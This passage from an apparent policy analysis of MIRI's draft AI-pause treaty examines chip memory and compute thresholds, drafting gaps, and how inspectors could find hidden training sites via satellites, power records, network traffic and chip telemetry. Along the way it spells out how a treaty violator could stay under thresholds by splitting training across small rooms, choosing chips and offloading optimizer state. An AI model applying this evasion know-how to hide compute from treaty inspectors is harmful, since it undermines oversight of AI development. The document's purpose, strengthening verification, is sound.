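| GPT-4's compute | 16 GH200s | 2,304 GB | Yes |
| Llama 3.1-405B's compute | 50 A100s | 4,000 GB | Yes |
| GPT-5's compute | 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | No |
| 10^26 FLOP | 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | No |

The memory threshold doesn't affect the smallest run, because a model of 91 billion parameters is already the right size for it. This is a problem for MIRI's draft, since that run exceeds the draft's own limit. The two-room run costs $1.6 million with or without the memory clause. The clause would also do little against a violator in a hurry. Passing the limit in six months takes about ten rooms, and each could hold 16 H100s instead of 16 GH200s, at the same speed and a slightly lower price.

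The largest runs escape for a different reason. Their cheapest arrangement already splits each copy of the model between two rooms, and once the developer has accepted that penalty, extra memory matters less than computing speed per dollar, which favors H100s. At Rahman's prices, an H100 provides about 79 billion 8-bit operations per second per dollar, and a GH200 about 71 billion. A100s do not support 8-bit training and provide about 45 billion 16-bit operations per second per dollar.

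The memory threshold therefore matters mainly for runs between about 3 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP. That range is still important because it includes the estimated compute of GPT-4 and the runs that give the most capability for the money, such as the seven-node run that matches DeepSeek-V3. An evader going well past MIRI's limit also has to pass through it, and one who wanted a dangerous model would probably go that far.

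Even within this range, the effect depends on the evader's internet connection. The table assumes 100 Mbit/s. At 300 Mbit/s, the cheapest way to reach 10^25 FLOP is 23 rooms of 16 H100s for $18.6 million, and at 1 Gbit/s it is 16 rooms for $12.9 million. Both stay within the memory threshold. Faster links let the replicas synchronize more often, so fewer replicas can do the same useful work. In the simulator, the cheaper chips then become the better choice, even though the model has to be smaller. The model from the 1 Gbit/s run is slightly worse than the one from the original 34 rooms, with quality-adjusted compute of 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP against 6.4 × 10^24. An evader could more than cancel the cost of the memory clause by paying for better broadband, which costs very little compared with the chips.

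If MIRI halved both limits, to eight H100-equivalents and 640 GB, almost all the benefit against a training run of 10^24 FLOP would come from the lower speed limit. One room could hold a model of about 46 billion parameters, which is best trained with 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the assumptions used above, an evader who trained it with 10^24 FLOP instead would still get about 85 per cent of the value of that compute. But the rooms would be half as fast, so the evader would need at least twice as many.

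### A rule about registration

The memory threshold changes how good a model an evader gets from a given number of operations, and how many rooms the evader needs to get a better one. It cannot prevent anyone from performing those operations, since 16 H100s are as fast as 16 GH200s.

The memory threshold also means that some rooms count as unregistered clusters by themselves. An inspector who finds 50 A100s in a rented building now only has to count them, whereas under the old definition the inspector had to show that they were linked to chips elsewhere. Evaders can get around this by switching chips, because the owner of 16 H100s can still claim that the room is legal by itself.

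The clause does not help inspectors find a hidden room. It only requires registration, and people who intend to break a treaty do not register. MIRI's April announcement said that the change closed the loophole, but Rahman's paper states that the threshold "does not make evasion impossible". The paper rates the measure as moderately effective against both states and other evaders, with a low burden on everyone else.

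The extra $15 million is unlikely to deter a serious violator. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an overview of the team's recent papers, describes even a cost of almost $4 billion as unappealing but not prohibitive for someone with a strong enough motive. The additional sites matter more, because each one needs chips, premises and staff that somebody might notice.

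## Which chips and machines a memory threshold would miss or wrongly include

An H100 has 80 GB of memory and, by definition, one H100-equivalent of speed. A group of chips with more memory per H100-equivalent than this reaches the memory threshold first, while a group with less reaches the compute threshold first. The memory clause therefore restricts some chips severely and others not at all.

### The limits chip by chip

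The draft agreement currently sets the limits at 15,824 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,280 GB of memory. The table shows how many whole chips of each type fit within each limit.

Manufacturers often advertise a chip's speed with sparsity, which lets the chip skip half of the multiplications. The draft excludes this speedup, so it counts Nvidia's H100 at 989 trillion FLOP/s rather than the 1,979 trillion on the data sheet. Nvidia's H200 figure must be halved too. The B200 figures come from Lenovo Press, and the A100 and Google TPU v6e figures come from Rahman.

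| Chip | Speed (trillion FLOP/s, 16-bit) | Memory (GB) | Chips under compute threshold | Chips under memory threshold | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 80 | 50 | 16 | Memory |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 80 | 16 | 16 | Equal |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 141 | 16 | 9 | Memory |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 | 106 | 13 | Memory |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 180 | 7 | 7 | Equal |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | 288 | 7 | 4 | Memory |
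| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 288 | 3 | 4 | Compute |
| AMD MI455X | 5,000 | 432 | 3 | 2 | Memory |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 500 | 144 | about 30 | 8 | Memory |
| Google TPU v6e | 918 | 32 | 17 | 40 | Compute |

The entries for the B300 and the Ascend 950 are less certain than the rest. Nvidia gives 2.1 TB for a server with eight B300s, which is less than eight times 288 GB, but only four chips fit under the memory threshold either way. Huawei has announced 1,000 trillion FLOP/s for the Ascend 950 in 8-bit arithmetic, and the table's 16-bit figure, half of that, is an assumption. Epoch AI gives 144 GB for the 950DT and 128 GB for the 950PR, and ten 950PRs would fit under the memory threshold.

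The memory clause matters most for the A100, the H20 and Huawei's chips. Several of the newest chips have close to the H100's ratio of memory to compute, with 79 GB per H100-equivalent for the B200, 71 GB for Rubin and 85 GB for AMD's MI455X. Three MI455Xs hold 1,296 GB, which is only 16 GB over the limit.

The Rubin row also shows that the draft's two definitions of an H100-equivalent, by 16-bit speed or by total processing power (speed times bits), can give different counts. They agree for an H100, but a Rubin chip is more than four times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so it counts as 4 H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed and almost 9 by 8-bit processing power. As a result, three Rubin chips fit under the compute threshold if the draft is read as using 16-bit speed, but only one fits if it is read as using processing power.

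At 40 per cent utilisation, three Rubins could perform 10^24 operations in 8-bit arithmetic in about 18 months, while 16 H100s would take two and a half years. US export rules avoid this problem by using a chip's highest processing power in any number format, and the draft could do the same.

### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US limits on chip speed so it could be sold in China. The chip has 96 GB of memory and runs at 148 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. An official data sheet is hard to find. In the forum thread *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a buyer asked Nvidia for one and was referred to the sales team. A treaty would therefore need its own agreed list of chip specifications, or owners could dispute the count.

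Under a rule based only on speed, the calculation is

15,824 ÷ 148 = 106.9, so 106 chips may go unregistered

106 × 96 GB = 10,176 GB

The room would have eight times the memory of 16 H100s. At 14 bytes per parameter, it could hold a 727-billion-parameter model during training, not counting activations. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would just fit. But the room would be no faster than 16 H100s, so it would perform only about 8 × 10^23 operations in 740 days of 8-bit training at 40 per cent utilisation. Matching DeepSeek-V3's training compute in the same time would take at least five such rooms, not counting any efficiency lost by distributing the training.

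With the memory threshold, the limit becomes

1,280 ÷ 96 = 13.3, so 13 chips

Thirteen H20s hold 1,248 GB, enough to train a model of 89 billion parameters, but together they are only about as fast as two H100s. An evader who had only H20s would need at least 11 such rooms to perform 10^24 operations in 740 days. An evader with H100s would need only two rooms, because a room of H100s with nearly the same memory is eight times as fast. The memory threshold therefore most restricts developers whom export controls have already limited to slow chips with large memories.

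### The burden on lawful owners

Rahman rates the burden of the memory threshold as low, partly because a typical eight-chip server has 640 GB. Servers with A100s or H100s do have that much, but the servers on sale now have much more. Nvidia (2026) lists 1,440 GB for its DGX B200.

| Machines in one place | Speed (H100-equivalents) | Memory (GB) | Over which threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server, 8 H100s | 8 | 640 | Neither |
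| One server, 8 H200s | 8 | 1,128 | Neither |
| Two servers, 16 H200s | 16 | 2,256 | Memory only |
| Two servers, 16 H20s | 2.4 | 1,536 | Memory only |
| Three servers, 24 A100s | 7.6 | 1,920 | Memory only |
| One server, 8 B200s | 18 | 1,440 | Both |
| One server, 8 B300s | 18 | 2,100 | Both |
| One server, 8 Rubins | 32 | 2,300 | Both |
| One tray, 4 MI455Xs | 20 | 1,728 | Both |

The AMD tray is part of a 72-chip rack in AMD's design, so few people would own one by itself. A single B200 or B300 server is a much more common purchase, and it must be registered even without the memory clause. The clause adds a burden only for owners of the hardware in the "memory only" rows. Two H20 servers would need nearly 17 years to perform 10^24 operations, so registering them does little to prevent a run at one site, though they could serve as a node in a larger run.

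When Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s, that many chips filled two servers and cost about $500,000. One B300 server now starts at $460,000, according to the reseller eSaitech's price list, *NVIDIA HGX B300 GPU Servers*. It draws about 14 kW, according to Nvidia. Hardly any individual would buy one, but a university department or a small company might. Rahman doesn't estimate how many such owners there are.

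Under Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues, registered chips must be in a declared facility that inspectors can reach, perhaps within 12 hours of an international airport. The government must list the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update the list every 90 days. Moving a chip requires 14 days' notice and the agency's approval. A broken chip counts as a working one until the agency certifies its destruction, and nobody may salvage its parts without permission.

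Article V also asks governments to avoid keeping AI chips alongside unrelated computers, as many universities do in their machine rooms. Scher and colleagues do not think it would be too hard for small owners to move their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely. That is reasonable for most research, but less so for a hospital that must keep patient records on its own premises. The burden looks low for individuals and moderate for institutions that own one or two recent servers.

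Lawful users also have good reasons to want a lot of memory. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* explains that the H200's extra memory helps most when a model processes long texts, and Nvidia promotes the B300's memory as a way to run DeepSeek-R1 on fewer chips. A chip with a large memory and low speed is comparatively good for inference and bad for training. Supporters of a pause want manufacturers to make such chips, but the memory threshold is strictest on these chips.

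Shorter number formats reduce the conflict. TrendForce, citing the Chinese site 163.com, reports that storing weights in 4 bits cuts the memory needed to run a 70-billion-parameter model from 140 GB to 35 GB. At the same rate, the weights of DeepSeek-R1 would take about 340 GB. A small firm could therefore run a very large published model for a modest number of users and stay well below 1,280 GB.

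### What counts as accelerator memory

The draft agreement limits "accelerator memory" but does not define the term. MIRI's April post uses the same term in the treaty text, but describes the limit as 1,280 GB of "high-bandwidth memory". High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. Most accelerators built for data centres use it, while ordinary graphics cards use a cheaper kind called GDDR.

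Rendering farms, which produce images for films and games, are exempt from the memory threshold only if "accelerator memory" means HBM. Rahman writes that they are exempt because their graphics cards use GDDR. But the draft's definition of AI chips includes GPUs and any other hardware that owners could effectively repurpose for AI, so a literal reading of "accelerator memory" includes GDDR. Under that reading, a farm with 54 cards of 24 GB each would exceed the threshold.

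The compute threshold might not cover that farm. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so between 48 and 160 ordinary consumer cards would fit under the threshold.

However, exempting GDDR would leave a gap. TweakTown reports that Chinese companies have rebuilt Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards as AI accelerators, and Pluralis-8B was trained mostly on consumer cards. An owner of Huawei's 950PR could also claim that a clause about HBM does not apply to it. TrendForce calls the chip's memory self-developed HBM, while Epoch AI calls it custom memory.

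Defining the two kinds by speed instead of by name would not separate them cleanly, because their speeds overlap. The 950PR moves 1.6 TB of data per second to and from its memory, and Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card moves about 1.8 TB.

Some machines let an ordinary processor and an AI chip use each other's memory. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 TB of HBM and another 54 TB of processor memory, according to GIGABYTE, and is far above both thresholds whether or not the processor memory counts. What counts matters more for small machines, such as desktop computers in which the processor and graphics chip share a single pool of memory. Eleven of these with 128 GB each in one office would exceed 1,280 GB on a literal reading, although together they might be slower than two H100s.

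The third kind is ordinary server memory, which is attached to the processor and which the AI chips can reach only through a slower connection. A developer can keep part of the training state there. Neither wording seems to cover this memory, and Rahman's figures for each node exclude it. If the treaty did count it, the limit would have to be much higher, because the processor in an eight-chip Vera Rubin server can have 1.5 TB of it.

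The draft also leaves "physically co-located" undefined. Separate research groups in one university building might have to add their chips together.

### Methods that change how much memory training needs

Standard 8-bit training uses 14 bytes per parameter. The optimizer's averages and the 32-bit copy of the weights take up 12 of them, so a developer can save the most memory there.

DeepSeek stored both averages in 16 bits when it trained DeepSeek-V3 and observed no loss of quality. In 2021, Tim Dettmers and others stored them in 8 bits and matched the results of 32-bit storage on language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The developer can also move all 12 bytes to ordinary server memory. This slows training, but the delay can be small because the chips use the optimizer's numbers only once per step.

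The table shows how these changes affect the largest model that 1,280 GB can hold and the size of the best training run for that model at 20 tokens per parameter. It leaves out activations, so the real models would be smaller.

| Method | Bytes per parameter on the chips | Largest model | Best size of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit training | 14 | 91 billion | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Averages in 16 bits | 10 | 128 billion | 2.0 × 10^24 |
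| Averages in 8 bits | 8 | 160 billion | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| Averages and 32-bit copy in server memory | 2 | 640 billion | 4.9 × 10^25 |

All three methods weaken the threshold. With 8-bit averages, 16 H100s could hold the same 160-billion-parameter model that the simulator trains on rooms of 16 GH200s, which the memory clause is supposed to prevent. The drafter would have to cut the threshold to about 730 GB to restore its original effect, and even a single H20 server, with 768 GB, would then have to be registered. The threshold would do little against a developer who moves the optimizer's numbers off the chips, unless the treaty also limited server memory. None of these methods makes the chips faster, so the evader would still need many rooms for a large run.

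Using shorter number formats for the calculation itself saves much less memory. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit weights saves only half a byte out of 14 per parameter. The fourfold saving that TrendForce reports applies to running a model, which needs no optimizer.

Mixture-of-experts models, by contrast, usually need more memory than ordinary models with the same training compute. DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so training it takes about as much compute as training an ordinary model with 37 billion parameters. But the chips have to store all 671 billion, which at 14 bytes each take 9.4 TB, compared with about 520 GB for the ordinary model. An evader would have to split each copy among eight rooms of 16 H100s. The threshold therefore prevents an evader from using this very efficient design while keeping each copy in one room, though a smaller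 mixture-of-experts model could still outperform an ordinary model that uses the same memory.

### What export controls measure

The United States already restricts some chips partly based on the speed of their memory, but not its capacity. The controls began in October 2022 with limits that Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes as performance thresholds. Ansari points out that these limits provide no way to detect buyers who combine many weaker chips.

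The US government added export controls based on memory as chips like the H20 showed the weakness of limits based on processing speed. In December 2024 it restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory as a separate component if its bandwidth exceeded 2 GB per second for each square millimetre of package area. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that selling the H20 to China would need a licence, as would selling any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its bandwidth to other chips. A rule in January 2026 allowed case-by-case licences for some faster chips if their total memory bandwidth was below 6,500 GB per second.

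Bandwidth largely determines how fast a chip can generate text, so these rules are well suited to limiting another country's inference. They are less suited to a treaty that permits inference but limits training. The H20 has eight times as much memory as the H100 relative to its computing speed, but only about 20 per cent more bandwidth, so a bandwidth limit would miss most of that difference in memory.

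Export controls are more useful as a model for monitoring supply. MIRI's notes on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggest monitoring HBM production and say that a large HBM capacity helps identify AI chips. Article VII of the same version would let the agency limit the memory bandwidth of registered chips to help distinguish inference from training.

### Options for the drafter

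Every way of repairing the clause either burdens more lawful owners or leaves more memory unregistered.

| Drafting choice | Cost to lawful users | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Count only HBM | Lowest: graphics cards and shared-memory desktops are exempt | Converted gaming cards, and perhaps custom memory |
| Count all memory attached to AI chips | Some rendering farms and offices must register | Training state in server memory |
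| The same, but only for groups faster than 4 H100-equivalents | Two H20 servers and most offices are exempt, but many rendering farms are not | Up to 26 H20s with 2,496 GB |
| Also count server memory in machines with AI chips | Highest: many single servers must register | Little, if inspectors can check it |
| Raise both thresholds to allow one B300 server | Departments and firms with one such server are exempt | Rooms able to train a model of about 165 billion parameters |

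Raising the thresholds would be a poor trade-off. A compute-optimal training run for a 165-billion-parameter model takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the training limit, and owners of a single Rubin server would still have to register.

The third option seems the best basis for a definition. The 26 H20s it exempts would need about ten years to perform 10^24 operations, so an evader would have to run many such rooms together. The treaty could reduce the burden further by allowing lighter registration for anyone who owns only one server, or whose chips exceed only the memory threshold. These owners, such as a university with one B300 server, would declare their chips and admit inspectors occasionally, but could keep the machines where they are. The agency would then have more sites to inspect.

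## Finding unregistered sites by satellite, power and internet traffic

Registration gives inspectors a list of the chips that owners chose to declare, and an evader's chips will be missing from it. Hidden capacity means chips that could break the agreement and that the monitoring authority does not know about. Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, who wrote *How to Catch a GPU* for the Existential Risk Observatory, treat finding it as one of three separate problems in verification:

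- Preventing escape means making sure that no monitored site breaks the rules.
- Preventing uncontrolled acquisition means making sure that newly made chips go to monitored sites.
- Detecting hidden capacity means finding every undeclared group of existing chips that is large enough to commit a violation.

As a crude last resort, governments can cut the power to a monitored data centre if inspectors cannot tell what its chips are doing, and they can halt chip production, because only a handful of companies make the essential parts. Neither measure stops chips that nobody has found. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect detection of hidden sites to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. They try to find the size of site below which each detection method stops working.

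If every new chip went to a monitored site, the authority would have to search only once, when the agreement started. MIRI's draft does not require governments to register every chip, so the authority would have to keep searching for as long as the agreement lasted.

### How the signs fade with size

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a data centre's main outward signs are its power supply and cooling equipment. The first three rows of the table use Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates. The last row extends them to the largest room that MIRI's draft leaves unregistered. The final column assumes 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation.

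| H100-equivalents at one site | Power | Usual cooling | What else looks like this | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus hospitals, hotels and cold stores | 1 month |
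| 100 | 100 kW | Packaged air conditioners | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus millions of mid-size businesses in the US alone | 10 months |
| 16 | 16 kW | One large air conditioner | Shops, restaurants and offices | 5 years |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of its building. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres. Among US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres, only 3 per cent have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. An analyst can therefore look for a row of towers beside a fairly small building.

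A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents usually has a set of long cooling units on the roof or on a concrete pad instead of cooling towers. Many hospitals and supermarkets have the same units. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and uses a type of air conditioner found on 43 per cent of US commercial buildings.

A room of 16 H100-equivalents needs about as much cooling as a large American house in summer. The 16 kW estimate for the room may be slightly low. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 237 MW for the equipment at a site with 199,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.2 kW each, which implies 19 kW for the room. The difference doesn't matter for detection, because both figures are less than 1/500 of 10 MW.

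The total load depends on the run:

| Simulated run | Nodes | H100-equivalents | Load per site | Total load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 32 | 16 kW | 32 kW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 544 | 16 kW | 0.54 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | 75,296 | 16 kW | 75 MW |

Only the largest run would exceed 10 MW in one building, so only that run needs to be split up to escape satellites. Either of the other two could run in a single undeclared building and still be far below the size that anyone has shown to be visible from space. Splitting a smaller run mainly provides legal cover, because each room is then lawful by itself.

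The 10 MW line therefore works much better for treaties with high compute limits. An undeclared building just below it would take about eight years to perform 10^27 operations, so satellites would be an obstacle to anyone breaking a ban set at that level from a single site, but the same building could pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 in three days.

### The evidence for 10 MW

The case for 10 MW is based partly on engineering, since cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW, and partly on one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program that uses satellite images to determine whether a site is a data centre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed four, with capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the four was a small university cluster.

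Those four were the only sites below 10 MW in the sample, so they are very weak evidence for the size at which detection starts to fail. The largest site missed was 3.2 MW and the sample had none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis and that a more determined effort might find smaller sites.

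The test could also make the method look better than it is. Searching a country for data centres is harder than recognising one, because a search has to cope with false alarms. The share of data centres that a program recognises does not measure how many false alarms it raises. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would give inspectors a thousand false leads.

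Researchers using open sources have had good results with large sites. Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Google's Omaha site from satellite images, regulatory filings and a model that infers power from visible cooling equipment, but it can only speculate about which part of Google uses the chips. Its worldwide search for large data centres has located sites holding 15 per cent of the 20.2 million leading AI chips. The search deliberately left out small sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many data centres below 100 MW may not appear in news reports and databases, and could together hold a lot of compute.

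Heat is another possible sign. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, because computing hardware gives off so much heat. According to DataCentreNews UK, the satellite company SatVu offers thermal images by day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres and hopes eventually to photograph a site up to 20 times a day. This should help find buildings that use megawatts, but a room of 16 H100s gives off about as much heat as eight electric heaters, and many buildings do that for ordinary reasons.

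Aircraft and drones can photograph details a few centimetres across and view a building from the side, but they too show only the outside. They also need access to the airspace, which a state running a hidden site could refuse. Sensors that pick up vibration, sound or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the site. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore class them as a way to confirm a suspected site, especially an underground one, rather than to search for sites.

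### Electricity records

A data centre uses a lot of power at a nearly constant rate, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. An authority with access to utility records could look for that flat pattern. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the authority could also use a site's energy use to estimate roughly how many operations were performed there. They think coarse measurements may reveal only large violations, and they list compute spread over many small sites as one weakness of such methods.

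Even at 10 MW, a flat load is not enough to identify AI chips, because cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. The US government has counted 137 of these mines, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. Their average capacity of 75 MW equals the total load of the largest simulated run. At 16 kW, shop refrigerators and telephone equipment also produce flat loads. The 16 kW room would use about 140,000 kWh a year, as much as a dozen or so American homes, so it would stand out in a house but not in a business district.

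National electricity totals are no help either, because the United States uses more than 450 GW on average and the 4,706-node run would add less than 0.02 per cent to that. Wasil and colleagues had suggested applying to data centres the method economists have used on China, comparing its electricity use with its reported growth to check whether the growth was exaggerated.

Power records are more useful when combined with images, because a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of electricity. But getting the records requires the utilities' cooperation, and a government that was cheating would control both the utilities and the records.

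Large networks do have one weakness that small ones lack. If inspectors have a probability p of visiting any given node, and the visits are independent, their chance of reaching at least one of n nodes is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 per cent, the chance of reaching at least one node is 2 per cent for a run with two nodes, 29 per cent for one with 34, and nearly 100 per cent for one with 4,706. Even if p is 0.1 per cent, the chance for 4,706 nodes is 99 per cent. Poor screening could therefore be good enough against the largest runs, provided that inspectors recognised what they had found. But visiting 1 per cent of a million candidate buildings would mean 10,000 visits, most of which would inconvenience innocent people.

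### Sites that someone is trying to hide

All these estimates are for sites that nobody has tried to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten write that even 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out with full confidence" if the owner is actively hiding the site, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. Their only upper bound comes from sales figures, which leave perhaps a million chips unaccounted for.

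Intelligence agencies, however, may see much more than open researchers do, because they have better satellites, intercepted communications and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that their figures leave out these sources. Nuclear inspectors already depend on such help. National intelligence agencies voluntarily give them tips about possible secret sites, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). Satellite images also help the International Atomic Energy Agency check what states declare and decide where to send inspectors.

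The comparison with nuclear programmes may overstate how easy covert AI research is to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects agencies to adapt methods once used against secret weapons programmes, but considers AI research harder to detect. Its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few chips. A nuclear programme has mines, enrichment plants and reactors.

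The agencies' advantage matters more for large sites. A hidden building with 50,000 chips has suppliers, builders and a large power connection, and an agency could plausibly learn of it from any of these. A sharper photograph would do little to help find a room of 16 chips if the building looks ordinary from outside.

Researchers who study verification generally favour combining several methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers satellite images and open-source reports most useful alongside inspections of suspect sites. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) likewise found that no single method was enough for the underwater sites they studied, and that construction and maintenance were easier to see than a finished site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*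 (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves because it considers rogue data centres so difficult to find.

### Internet traffic

When all the chips are in one building, they exchange updates over an internal network that outsiders cannot observe. Distributed training sends those updates over public lines, which creates a sign of training that a central data centre doesn't produce. Rahman writes that small nodes would leave enforcers relying on network monitoring and in-person observation.

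Internet traffic is a weak sign of covert training. Rahman finds that nodes of up to 16 H100-equivalents can train past 10^25 FLOP with less than 40 Mbit/s of traffic each. The average home connection can download at 310 Mbit/s and upload at 57 Mbit/s in the United States, and at 207 and 47 Mbit/s in China. Each room in the earlier two-room example similarly averages 40 Mbit/s, sending a compressed 2.5 GB update every 8.4 minutes.

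Rahman's comparison of connection speeds somewhat understates how unusual a training node's traffic would be, because few households use their full speed for long, while a node would exchange data day and night. At a steady 40 Mbit/s, it would send about 13 TB a month, while an average American household uses less than 1 TB. An internet provider could easily notice a customer like that in a residential street. The traffic would be less unusual for a business that stores security video or backups online.

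An internet provider that notices heavy traffic also can't easily tell whether it comes from a training run. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so the provider sees how much data a customer sends and where it goes, but not what it contains. Rahman expects a capable operator could make the traffic pattern unrecognisable, and rates monitoring by internet providers as "very low" in effectiveness against both states and other evaders. Rahman rates the burden on everyone else as medium and recommends against such monitoring, but notes that more research is needed.

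Limiting everyone's connection speed would hinder a hidden run more. In Rahman's simulator, the cheapest run of 10^25 FLOP costs $31 million at 100 Mbit/s but $2.8 billion at 10 Mbit/s, where it needs 3,082 nodes. The paper therefore rates bandwidth caps as highly effective against non-state evaders but gives them a low rating against states. It calls the burden "extreme" because governments would have to hold ordinary customers far below their current speeds. There are also too many customers to audit, and anyone who can buy a roomful of AI chips can afford a better connection.

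A cap would do much less against the smallest run that breaks MIRI's limit, though it would still slow the whole country's internet. At 10 Mbit/s, the 2.5 GB update in the two-room example takes 33 minutes to send. The rooms could keep training in the meantime if they synchronized every 120 steps instead of every 30. In the simulator's formula, with α at an assumed 0.06, this lowers the share of useful compute from about 91 to 88 per cent.

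Restricting the chips' own connections is a more practical idea. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that, with a year's preparation, governments could securely install devices that limit traffic to 100 Kb/s. At that speed, the update would take more than two days. But officials can attach these devices only to chips they have already found.

### More hopeful research on traffic

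Some experiments suggest that encrypted training traffic has a recognisable pattern. Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, studied federated learning, in which several machines send updates to a central server. They recorded the size, direction and timing of the data packets without reading their contents, then used 16 recordings to train programs to distinguish two kinds of neural network, one used for images and one for sequences. The best program classified all 23 test recordings correctly and two others got 22 right, although some recordings also contained ordinary web browsing.

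This experiment is only weak evidence for traffic monitoring. The machines were simulated on a single PC with a gaming graphics card, so the traffic never crossed the internet. Every recording contained training, so the experiment did not test whether the programs could distinguish training from a video call or a backup, which an inspector would need to know. Twenty-three correct answers are also consistent with a true error rate of up to about 12 per cent. Even an error rate of 1 per cent would flag 10,000 of every million innocent customers.

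Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more optimistic, but they would have cloud companies do the monitoring instead. They consider a developer who splits a large run among several cloud accounts or companies so that each piece stays below a reporting threshold. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much data goes in and out. In their scheme, the companies would also verify customers' identities and report large jobs to a regulator.

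The method first flags any job whose total operations, speed or internal bandwidth exceeds a set level. For a legal limit of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging jobs from 10^24, so that pieces of a larger run also count. The method then adds up the operations of flagged jobs that follow one another, along with those of simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a certain amount of data. If the total exceeds the legal limit, an inspector investigates. Seferis and Fist point out that a disguised job must still perform the operations that training needs, even if the disguise adds other activity. They accept that the method will cause some needless inspections because they consider this better than missing a forbidden run.

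They argue that low-communication training would not defeat this method. The early DiLoCo experiments they cite cut traffic about 500-fold, and they expect that even after a 1,000-fold cut, the remaining traffic would be large and regular enough to detect. More recently, Covenant-72B's compression and 30-step interval together cut traffic about 2,200-fold compared with exchanging full 16-bit updates at every step. Their argument may still hold inside a cloud data centre, because they assume that a normal training job there exchanges no data with the outside world, so even 40 Mbit/s would look suspicious. They say the method would fail if separate jobs could train while exchanging almost no data.

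Seferis and Fist support their scheme by working through possible ways to evade it, but they don't test it on real cloud records. The scheme also assumes that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, which is reasonable for the largest runs but not for a run of 10^24 FLOP on 32 chips. It could still make renting chips from a major cloud company risky for an evader. But if the evader buys the chips and puts them in rented rooms, no cloud company keeps those records.

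## Detecting training on registered chips

A company could evade the pause without hiding any chips by registering a large data centre, declaring that it only serves existing models to customers, and using some of its chips for a forbidden training run. Several registered sites could share the job using the low-communication methods described earlier. At a site with 100,000 H100s, one per cent of the chips could perform 10^24 operations in about a month.

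Inspectors can learn from registration where these chips are, but not what they are used for. They need to distinguish inference from large training runs, because MIRI's draft permits the first and forbids the second. Every method of doing this works only on chips that inspectors already know about, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* accepts that such checks cannot rule out training in secret data centres.

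### The chip's own counters

Nvidia's chips continuously report figures such as their power draw, temperature and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether nine of these figures, read once a second, are enough to detect training. Reading them does not slow the chip. They contain no code, data or weights, so a company could share them without giving away its secrets.

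Simple rules of thumb don't reliably distinguish training from other workloads, even though the backward pass makes training use roughly three times as much energy per token as inference. Rahman and Tajdari found that 101 of the 286 non-training configurations they examined had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic typical of training, so they relied on how the readings change over time.

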